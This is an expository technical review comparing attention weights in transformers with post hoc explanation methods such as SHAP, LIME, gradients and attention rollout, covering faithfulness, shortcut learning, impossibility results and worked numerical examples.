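# Attention weights as built-in explanations of transformers, compared with post hoc explanation

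## What attention weights are and what it means to explain a model

A transformer is a neural network that treats its input as a list of small units and repeatedly updates each unit with information from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. It now underlies large language models, and scientists also train transformers on images, proteins, genes and particle collisions. At each update the network computes attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each unit contributes. A trained transformer produces these weights on every run and they are easy to plot, so many researchers read them as an explanation of the model's output. Others prefer to explain the trained model with a separate procedure, such as deleting parts of the input and recording how the output changes. The two approaches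 can give different explanations of the same prediction.

### From tokens to attention weights

The units are called tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of one. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Data visualization empowers", which becomes four tokens because "empowers" splits into "em" and "powers". A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches 16 pixels wide yields 196 tokens. In scientific models, a token may be an amino acid, a gene or a particle.

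The network first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) learned during training. In the original transformer, this list has 512 entries. The network then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because nothing else in the design represents token order.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it, so the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, leaving aside a rescaling step called normalisation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It matters for reading attention maps because a token's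 own content continues up the residual stream whatever the attention weights are.

Inside the attention part, three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, multiply each token's vector and give a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how well the two match. The value holds the content that a token passes on. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

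$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key. For $n$ tokens, $QK^\top$ is an $n \times n$ table of scores. The softmax function works along each row and converts the scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ into attention weights:

$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Suppose a token's scores with three tokens are 1.79, 1.10 and 0 after division by $\sqrt{d}$. Their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 10. The attention weights are therefore 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the output for that token is $0.6v_1+0.3v_2+0.1v_3$.

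Softmax makes the weights in a row add up to 1, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three scores leaves them at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A reader therefore cannot tell from a weight of 0.6 whether a token matched well or just less badly than the others. Softmax also gives every token a weight above zero unless the designers mask it, as they do in text-generating models for tokens that come later in the sequence.

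Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ is meant to keep the weights from concentrating on a single token. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so vectors with more entries tend to produce scores of larger magnitude. The original model has $d=64$ and divides by 8. Without that division, the scores in the example would be 14.32, 8.80 and 0, and the first token would get 99.6% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores make the softmax gradients too small for training to work well.

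Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. The original transformer has eight heads per layer, each with its own learned matrices. A further matrix, $W_O$, maps a head's result back into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe a head as moving information from one token to another, a process with two separable parts. The attention weights, which are the only part an attention map shows, determine which tokens the information comes from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information is moved and how it enters the residual stream at the destination token.

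BERT, a widely studied language model, has 144 heads, so it produces 144 attention maps for a 20-token sentence. Each map is a table of 400 weights, which makes 57,600 weights in total. A published figure shows one of these maps or some combination of them, and the way of combining them is itself a method.

### Two meanings of "weight"

Researchers also use the word "weights" for a model's trained parameters, which are easy to confuse with attention weights. The entries of $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are parameters, and they stay fixed after training. In the original transformer, $W_Q$ has 512 × 64 = 32,768 entries per head, however long the sentence is. Attention weights are intermediate results that the network computes anew for each input. Each head produces 100 of them for ten tokens and 400 for twenty. Both kinds of weights appear in the formula that Elhage and colleagues use for the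 attention pattern, $A=\text{softmax}(x^\top W_Q^\top W_K x)$, which omits the scaling. The attention weights in $A$ change with the input $x$, while the matrices stay the same.

| Phrase | What "weight" refers to | Changes with the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, alignment weight | An output of softmax | Yes |
| Weighted sum of value vectors | The attention weights | Yes |
| Model weights, open-weight model | Trained parameters | No |
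| Weight inspection | Trained parameters | No |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Trained parameters, most of them zero | No |

An attention map applies to only one input, so a general claim about the model requires either many maps or a study of the parameters.

### How attention came to be read as explanation

The practice of reading attention weights as explanations is older than the transformer. Early neural translation systems encoded the whole source sentence in one fixed-length vector, and their quality fell sharply on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead kept a separate vector $h_j$ for each source word. Before producing target word $i$, their network computed a weighted sum $c_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j$, with the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ coming from a softmax. They then plotted the weights as a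 grid of grey squares, with English words along one side and French words along the other. Most of the large weights lay on the diagonal. Where the two languages order words differently, the weights followed the reordering. For "European Economic Area", the French "zone" lined up with "Area", and the next two French words lined up with "Economic" and then "European". They wrote that the grid shows which source positions "were considered more important" for each translated word.

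That was a reasonable conclusion about translation, because anyone who knows both languages can check an alignment, and *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) printed reference alignments next to its own attention plots. But the published evidence was thin (four sentences, three of them drawn at random from a filtered set), and the conclusion relied on an inference that is easy to miss. The network computes the vector $h_j$ by running over the sentence in both directions, so $h_j$ carries information about the whole sentence, with most emphasis on the words around word $j$. A bright square marks a position inside the network, which does not by itself show that the word at that position mattered.

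Vaswani and colleagues carried the practice over to transformers. They mentioned as a side benefit that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and reported that many heads seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of the sentence. Later users also treated attention maps as the reason for a classifier's label. A bilingual reader can check a translation map because it pairs words with words, but a classifier's map can't be checked this way. Several groups began testing this use in 2019, and *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still lists the difference between attention as a mechanism and attention as an explanation as an active research question.

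### Built-in explanation, post hoc explanation and weight inspection

A built-in explanation consists of quantities that the model already computes to reach its prediction. In a decision tree, for instance, the chain of yes-or-no questions that leads to the answer also explains it. Built-in explanations are also called inherent, intrinsic or ante hoc. *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships* (2025), a materials-science paper that uses attention as a built-in explanation, uses the term "ante hoc".

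A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to the finished model. SHAP, one of the most common, scores each input feature by how much the output changes when that feature is added, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added. Gradient methods measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each part of the input. Both produce attributions, which are scores meant to express how much each token contributes to the output.

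Weight inspection is a post hoc study of the trained parameters. Elhage and colleagues did this for very small transformers without feed-forward networks. In a one-layer model, they multiplied out each head's matrices into two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. This requires no input sentence. The first table gives the match between any query token and any key token, and the second gives how attending to a token affects the scores of possible next tokens.

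Larger models are much harder to read this way, though there is progress. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single parameters in two sparse and two dense transformers. For each parameter, an automated pipeline finds texts where removing the parameter changes the model's predictions, has a language model write a short description of when the parameter matters, and checks that description on new text. In the sparse transformers, 12 to 31% of the parameters passed, which leaves most without a short description even in the models that suit the method best.

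Researchers disagree about whether attention is an inherent or a post hoc explanation. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, reserve "inherent" for models that are interpretable by design, such as decision trees and linear models. Deep transformers were not designed to be interpreted through their attention maps, and Kadem and Zheng classify reading those maps as post hoc because it looks for patterns in a trained model without intervening on it. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, likewise list attention attribution alongside SHAP, a post hoc method. By contrast, *SPEAR* (2026), a paper on predicting material properties, argues that attention is an integral part of the predictive computation, whereas a post hoc method is applied to the model after training.

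There is little disagreement that the network computes attention weights during prediction and that people decide later to treat them as reasons. The dispute is over whether to call the explanation "built-in" because of the first fact or "post hoc" because of the second. "Built-in" fits *SPEAR* better than it fits a plot of attention heads from an off-the-shelf language model, because *SPEAR*'s training procedure constrains the attention weights to be physically meaningful. The paper acknowledges that plain attention is often spiky, noisy and unstable.

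Calling an explanation built-in or post hoc is not evidence that it is correct. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) attributes the appeal of the built-in approach to the belief that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and lists attention among the supposedly interpretable designs that were later criticized. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) class transformers as barely interpretable and say it is unclear how far interpretations of attention matrices reflect the underlying computation.

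### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards that earlier work had often treated as one. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of the forecast. If the explanation is persuasive but misrepresents how the model made the forecast, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

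An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would bear no relation to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude human ratings from tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

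They apply the same rule to built-in explanations, so a claim of inherent interpretability has to pass the same tests as any post hoc method. An attention map is an exact record of what softmax produced. But Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) note in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* that attention weights do not directly determine the output, so the tokens with high weights may not be the ones that drove the prediction.

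Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, so there will always be some input on which the explanation does not match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended purpose. This seems right, and it rules out calling attention faithful or unfaithful in general.

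### Claims about the model and claims about nature

Scientists usually want to learn about more than the model itself. A biologist who trains a transformer on gene activity, for example, hopes to learn about cells. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) calls this "phenomenon understanding" and distinguishes it from understanding of the model. An explanation can provide one without the other.

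In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using the same approach as recent high-scoring studies. In one data set, the images of infected patients came from a public collection assembled largely from scientific publications, and those of uninfected patients came from a single American hospital. The classifiers did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from elsewhere. Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted the laterality markers, small labels that show which side of the body is which. The style of these markers differed between the two sources. When the team swapped markers between images, a marker typical of the infected group raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the effect was significantly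 larger than that of swapping random patches of the same size.

So the maps correctly showed that the model relied on the markers, but they were useless as a guide to the disease. They came from post hoc methods applied to convolutional networks, an older design for images, but a perfectly faithful attention map would have highlighted the same markers.

Oh and Jin argue that a better model would not solve this problem, because even a faithful explanation of an accurate model would not reveal how nature works. Accuracy measures how well the model's predictions match nature's outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither takes nature's mechanism into account, so neither can show that the model reaches its answers the way nature does. Oh and Jin grant that accuracy is enough for someone who only wants to trust the predictions, but say that claims about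 mechanism need outside support from independent theory, systems whose workings are already known, or experiments on the phenomenon itself. They hold that a faithful explanation only describes an instrument until it has such support, and can then count as a hypothesis worth testing.

In the X-ray study, for example, some of the shortcuts carried over from one data set to the other, including differences in how patients were positioned. A classifier could use these shortcuts to keep part of its accuracy at a new hospital, so a good score on outside data would not have shown that it was detecting the disease.

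Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, described a related choice in computing SHAP-style scores. Suppose two genes rise and fall together and a model uses only one of them. A score that is true to the model gives the unused gene no credit, while one that is true to the data gives it some, because its activity also carries information about the outcome. They argued that the right choice depends on the application, and different choices did better in their two test cases, credit risk and biological discovery. Even a score that is true to the data doesn't show that a gene causes the outcome, since both genes may be responding to a third.

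The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If a map had highlighted the lungs while the classifier was relying on the marker, a radiologist would have found the map convincing because it pointed to where the disease appears. But the map would have been wrong about what the model used to make its prediction.

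## Choosing between a built-in and a post hoc explanation

### The case for reading attention weights

The main argument for a built-in explanation is that attention weights take part in the prediction, so changing one can change the output. Many post hoc methods bring in something the model never used. LIME fits a simple substitute model around one input, SHAP compares the input with background examples, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from an artificial baseline, such as an all-black image. These choices affect the result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tried integrated gradients with two baselines and found that one generally worked better, but they could not tell in advance which one. Reading a single head's map involves no such choice, although merging many heads into one map involves several.

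Attention weights also take almost no extra computation, because the network computes them in the same forward pass as the prediction. For small tables of data, Bilodeau and colleagues ran SHAP with 100 background samples and 500 subsets of features, so explaining one input can take 50,000 evaluations of the model.

Attention weights describe pairs of positions. For a protein of 200 amino acids, one head gives 40,000 weights, while an ordinary attribution gives 200 scores, one per amino acid. A biologist who wants to know which amino acids touch in the folded protein needs pairwise values.

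Eggen and colleagues argue that an explanation should use the mechanisms known to be central to the model, which in a transformer means attention. This is a sensible reason to examine attention, but they also point out that attention weights provably cannot be Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates. Their own calculation uses gradients as well as attention weights.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

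Rudin (2018) makes the most influential case against post hoc explanation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches imperfectly is wrong for some inputs, and the user can't tell which ones.

An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions while relying on different features. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so the approximation could give weight to race even if COMPAS depended on it only through those correlations. Rudin would replace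 models like COMPAS with ones that people can read. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences had error rates similar to COMPAS's, which takes more than 130 inputs.

This part of the argument applies mainly to substitute models such as LIME's. A gradient is an exact derivative of the model, so it isn't an approximation in the same sense. Rudin's other objection, which also covers gradients, is that a heatmap shows which parts of an image a network relies on but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog.

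Rudin's figure labels those heatmaps "attention maps", and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) classes saliency maps, "also called attention maps", as post hoc. In both, the term covers heatmaps over pixels in general, so neither text settles whether the softmax weights in a deep transformer do better by this standard. The weights avoid the objection about approximation, since they are the model's own numbers. They do worse on the husky and the flute, though. An image classifier computes its attention weights before it scores any class, so the maps for the two classes would be identical.

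Rudin also requires the model's form to be constrained so that a person can follow its reasoning. A standard deep transformer has no such constraint, and its attention maps show only a small part of the computation. On balance, its attention weights don't meet Rudin's standard, even though they are built in.

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), which Rudin co-authored, presents an image classifier that comes closer. To score each class, it compares patches of a new image with stored patches from training images and adds up the similarity scores using learned weights. For one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the best match to a stored clay-colored sparrow's head scored 3.954, compared with 1.447 for a Brewer's sparrow's head. Chen and colleagues contrast this with attention-based models, which show which parts of a bird matter but not what those parts resemble. The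 classifier was about as accurate as the same network without the comparison step.

Rudin expects that simple, accurate models often exist, because when many different models fit a data set about equally well, at least one is probably simple enough to read. That is plausible for tables of meaningful variables but less certain for raw sequences. In genomics, researchers have long described the binding sites of regulatory proteins with position weight matrices, which list the probability of each DNA letter at each position. Farooq, Atito and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer models in genomics*, call these matrices efficient and interpretable, but note that they treat positions as independent and so miss patterns that depend on context. Rudin also proposed, more modestly, that anyone who introduces a black box should report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. Scientists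 who publish attention maps could easily do this.

### Known failures of post hoc methods

Rudin's objections are mostly conceptual, but post hoc methods have also failed experimental tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on the trained model at all. They randomized the parameters of a trained image classifier layer by layer, starting from the output, and recomputed the heatmaps after each layer. If a method explains what the model has learned, its map should change greatly when the learned parameters are replaced. Plain gradients and GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer, passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced the same map however much of the model they had randomized.

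Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after the team randomised several blocks of the network, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost immediately. The outline came from the input image, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values.

In another test, the team trained networks to memorise shuffled training labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits, although these networks did no better than chance on new images. An edge detector, which involves no model, also produced images much like some of the heatmaps.

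Later work suggests that the problem is limited to certain methods. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of a vision transformer designed for patch-level explanation also changed greatly. Passing this test doesn't make a map accurate, though, since a map can depend on the parameters and still highlight the wrong patches.

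Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a model's owner can deliberately make these two methods give misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP test a model on altered copies of the input, which often look unlike real data. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish these copies from real data. When the detector classified an input as real, their classifier based its decision only on race or, for a credit data set, on gender. Otherwise, it used a harmless feature.

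| Data set | LIME: sensitive feature displaced from first place | SHAP: same |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 100% of cases | 84% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% |

With two harmless features instead of one, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime. The disguise also changed some decisions on real cases in the SHAP attacks, where the disguised classifier matched the openly biased one on only 75 to 91% of them. Classifiers built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor who ran both could have caught them. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack.

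A scientist explaining their own model faces no such adversary, but the scores still partly reflect how the model behaves on inputs that would never occur. Attention does not protect against deliberate deception either, since other researchers have trained models that put little attention on forbidden words while still relying on them.

Post hoc methods also disagree with each other. Rudin and colleagues note that researchers often get different heatmaps from different methods and can't tell which, if any, is right. Some of this disagreement is harmless. For example, if a model computes $f = 2x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and the input is $x_1=0$ and $x_2=50$, the gradients are 2 and 0.1, so the first feature looks more important. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0 and 5, so the second feature looks more important. Both results are correct, because the gradient measures how sensitive the output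 is to each feature, while the product measures how much each feature added to this particular output.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more serious limitation. Their theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline examples:

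$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Suppose a user wants to know from a feature's score whether raising that feature slightly would raise the output. Whatever rule the user adopts, the worst-case rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin flip.

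The proof constructs a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen score for a feature. Because the score also depends on the baseline examples, one can change the model far from the input until it gets the chosen score, without changing its behaviour near the input. Two models can therefore give a feature the same score even though, near the input, one model's output rises with the feature and the other's falls. The theorem assumes a class of models flexible enough to allow such changes, as ordinary neural networks are.

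A worst case may be rare in practice, so they also trained ten networks, none of them transformers, on each of eight standard data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing on almost every task, both at telling the direction of a feature's effect and at telling whether the feature mattered at all. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular data sets, but on the three image data sets every method did about as well as guessing.

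Their remedy is to test the model directly, by changing the feature many times and recording the output each time. For ten features and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect an effect with over 90% probability and no false alarms.

The theorem does not cover attention weights, which are neither complete nor linear in this sense, but a simpler argument shows that they have a similar limit. Reversing the sign of every parameter in a classifier's final linear layer leaves all attention weights unchanged, but every feature that used to raise a class score now lowers it. Attention weights alone therefore cannot show whether a feature raises or lowers a class score.

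*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. The result applies to rankings by attention weight as well as by SHAP score. If two genes carry the same information, one trained model may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model will then change when someone retrains the model, unless it leaves the two genes unordered.

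### Choosing a method designed for the question

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) argues that the debate over attention overlooked methods better suited to its usual goal. Most papers on attention as explanation tried to identify which input words mattered most for a prediction, and were written for model developers. Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, which removes one word at a time, already existed for this purpose. These methods follow the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one step, when each position may already contain information from other words. Bastings and Filippova add that researchers often judge attention by comparing it with gradients, in which case they might as well use the gradients.

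"The Elephant in the Interpretability Room" (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) rejects the argument that attention is more convenient, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. It also cites Ding and colleagues, who found in 2019 that gradient-type methods recovered word alignments better than attention did in translation, the task where people first interpreted attention weights.

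Bastings and Filippova's argument is convincing about attention but less so about the alternatives. Integrated gradients was designed to show which inputs matter, but Bilodeau and colleagues later found that it performed close to random guessing on a version of that task. Bastings and Filippova themselves warn that deleting a word may change the output only because the resulting input is unnatural. They also acknowledge that a list of word scores is a very narrow kind of explanation. It is safer to define the question precisely and then choose or build a test that answers it.

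Some questions are about attention itself, and Bastings and Filippova consider it legitimate to study what individual heads do. They also accept that attention may help other users. In one experiment they cite, people finished a task faster with highlights from attention trained on human annotations. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) distinguish mechanistic interpretation, which concerns the operations inside a model, from functional interpretation, which concerns how outputs depend on inputs. An attention map is part of a mechanistic explanation, and it is misleading to present it as a functional one.

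### How the model's design changes the answer

In some models the two kinds of answer lie close together. Attention pooling is the simplest case. Pathologists' slides are too large to process whole, so a network encodes thousands of small patches separately, gives each an attention weight $\alpha_n$ and adds up the weighted patch vectors $v_n$ just before the output. Sun, Tessier and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology*, use a version in which only a linear classifier follows. Before the final conversion to a probability, its score is

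$$s=b+\sum_n \alpha_n\,(w\cdot v_n)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's parameters. Each patch therefore makes an exact contribution, $\alpha_n(w\cdot v_n)$, and the weight is only one factor in it. An invented example with three patches shows how much this matters:

| Patch | Attention weight | $w\cdot v_n$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
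| C | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.30 |

An attention map would highlight patch A, which contributes least, and it can't show that patch C counts against the diagnosis. The weights do refer to real places on the slide, because the network encodes each patch without seeing the others. A patch with a weight near zero also contributes almost nothing, unless its vector is very large.

Many pooling models put non-linear layers after the sum. The output is then $g(\sum_n \alpha_n v_n)$ for some non-linear function $g$, and there is no longer a unique way to divide it among the patches. Sun and colleagues say this is why patches with low attention can still contribute substantially.

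An additive model avoids the problem by applying $g$ to each weighted patch before adding up the results, $\sum_n g(\alpha_n v_n)$, so the parts sum exactly to the prediction and each part has a sign. Only the parts have these properties, and the attention weights are just one input to them. A part also doesn't equal the effect of deleting its patch. If patch B were removed from the example above, softmax would redistribute its weight, the weights of A and C would rise to 0.875 and 0.125, and the score would fall by about 0.46 instead of 0.40. Sun and colleagues also object that an additive model still shows only where the evidence lies. Their model adds a second branch that scores the selected patches on concepts that pathologists use, and its prediction is a weighted sum of those scores.

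The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a model for forecasting time series, solves a different problem. In a standard layer with $H$ heads, each head multiplies its attention weights $A_h$ by its own value vectors, so the average of the heads' maps corresponds to nothing the network computes. The Temporal Fusion Transformer gives all heads the same value matrix:

$$\sum_h A_h X W_V^h W_O^h \quad\text{becomes}\quad \Big(\tfrac{1}{H}\sum_h A_h\Big) X W_V W_O$$

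Here $X$ contains the vectors for all time steps. The averaged map is now exactly the table of weights that mixes the time steps, and a reader needs to look at only one map instead of $H$. But a recurrent network runs over the series beforehand, so the vector for Tuesday also contains information about Monday. Non-linear layers follow the attention step, and a second path carries information around it. The map shows which time steps the attention layer drew on, but it doesn't give the size or direction of their effect on the forecast.

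Attention weights offer the weakest guarantees as explanations in a standard deep transformer. Each weight is the exact share of one value vector in one head's output at one layer. Above the first layer, those value vectors no longer correspond to single input tokens, and no weight has a fixed relation to the model's output.

### Questions that decide the choice

The first thing to check is how many layers the model has. If it has a single attention step over separately encoded tokens, the weights at least correspond to the right parts of the input. If it has many layers, supporting a claim about input tokens requires gradients, ablation or a method that tracks information through the layers.

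The layers after the attention step matter just as much. If there is only a single linear layer, multiplying each weight by the classifier's score for that token gives exact contributions with negligible extra computation, so there is little reason to publish the weights alone. If the layers are non-linear, someone still designing the model can make it additive, but explaining a finished model requires a post hoc method.

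Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot separate evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. Post hoc heatmaps that show absolute values have the same limitation, because they discard the sign. In integrated gradients, the sign was the part that changed most clearly when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the model's weights.

Attention usually saves less compute than it first appears to. A gradient needs one extra backward pass, and removing each of an image's 196 patches in turn takes 197 forward passes, including one for the intact image. Only sampling methods and exhaustive queries need tens of thousands of evaluations. Even that is often practical for a single prediction that supports a published claim. It isn't practical for a screen of a million sequences, where attention can pick out candidates for a test that needs more compute.

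The last question is whether the claim is about the model or about nature. Interventions on the model can support a claim about that model. For a claim about nature, it helps to train several models and keep only the findings that recur, because models can rely on different correlated features from one training run to the next. A finding that recurs may still reflect a shortcut, like the markers on the chest X-rays, so the claim also needs evidence from outside the models.

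## Turning attention matrices into importance scores

BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention matrices per input. To reduce these to one importance score per word, you have to choose which row to read, how to combine the heads and how to combine the layers. Each choice can change which word gets the highest score.

### Which row to read

Row $i$ of an attention matrix contains the weights token $i$ gives to every token, including itself. BERT and many vision transformers add a classification token to the input and compute the predicted class from that token's final vector alone, so its row is the obvious one to read. In the last layer, it is the only row that affects the prediction. In earlier layers, the other rows do too, because they change the vectors that the classification token attends to later.

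The alternative is to average over all rows, which gives the attention that each token receives from the whole input. This suits a model that averages over tokens. Zhang and von Delft (2025), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons*, classify snapshots of electrons on a lattice with a model that has no classification token. The model computes class probabilities from each of the 64 lattice sites and averages them. In a text-generating model, the relevant row is the latest token's, because the model predicts the next token from it.

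The attention weights have to be averaged down each column, because each row adds up to 1 and averaging along the rows would give every token the same score.

Eggen and colleagues compared the two options on BERT classifiers. They masked the highest-scoring words and measured how far the model's output for the predicted class fell. A larger drop means that the masked words mattered more to the prediction. On sentences from film reviews, the drop was 0.134 for scores from the classification token's row, 0.098 for scores from attention between all pairs of words, and 0.070 for random scores.

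### How to combine heads

Most papers average the attention weights across heads, although a standard transformer has no such step. Suppose one head of twelve gives token B a weight of 0.9 and token A 0.05, while the other eleven give B 0.02 and A 0.2. The mean is about 0.19 for A and 0.09 for B, so A looks more important. Taking the maximum instead, which is not a step in the model either, gives A 0.2 and B 0.9. The mean favours tokens that get a little weight from many heads, while the maximum favours tokens that get a lot from any one head, even if that head hardly affects the output.

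A third option is to select heads, which is risky if the researcher picks the one whose map looks best. Even a fixed rule can fail. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) extracted word alignments from a German-to-English translation model, using the head that passed on the largest vectors on average. They trained the model five times, and the alignment error rate was between 23.6% and 25.7% in four runs but 77.5% in the fifth. Someone with only one trained model and no reference alignments could not have known whether the extracted alignments were good.

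### Attention rollout and attention flow

The simplest way to deal with multiple layers is to use only the last layer's weights, which papers often call "raw attention". But by that layer, each position's vector mixes information from many tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways of tracing the weights back to the input.

Attention rollout averages the heads in each layer and then averages the result with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the token's own content passing up the residual stream. It then multiplies the layers together:

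$$\hat A_l=\tfrac12 A_l+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A_L\cdots\hat A_2\hat A_1$$

Take two tokens and two layers:

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix},\quad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging with the identity gives

$$\hat A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\quad \hat A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.05&0.95\end{pmatrix}$$

In the last layer, the second token's attention weights are 0.1 and 0.9, which become 0.05 and 0.95 when averaged with the identity matrix. Its rollout score for the first input token is the sum of the two paths that lead there, 0.05 × 0.9 through the first position and 0.95 × 0.2 through the second, or 0.235. The score for the second input token is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.765. The first token's share has more than doubled from 0.1 because the second position had already taken in some of its content in the first layer.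 Without the identity matrix, the scores would be 0.44 and 0.56. The half-and-half split therefore has a large effect on the result, although it is a convention and isn't measured from the model.

Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest amount that can flow from a top-layer position to each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the first input token gets min(0.05, 0.9) + min(0.95, 0.2) = 0.25, and the second gets 0.05 + 0.8 = 0.85. The scores add up to more than 1 because the method calculates each flow separately. Eggen and colleagues cite a proof that attention flows are Shapley values, but those values divide up the flow through the attention graph, not the model's prediction.

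Flow also requires a lot of computation. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the number of tokens multiplies the computation by 16 for flow and by 4 for rollout. *AtMan* (2023), a paper on explaining generative models, rules out flow for large language models for this reason.

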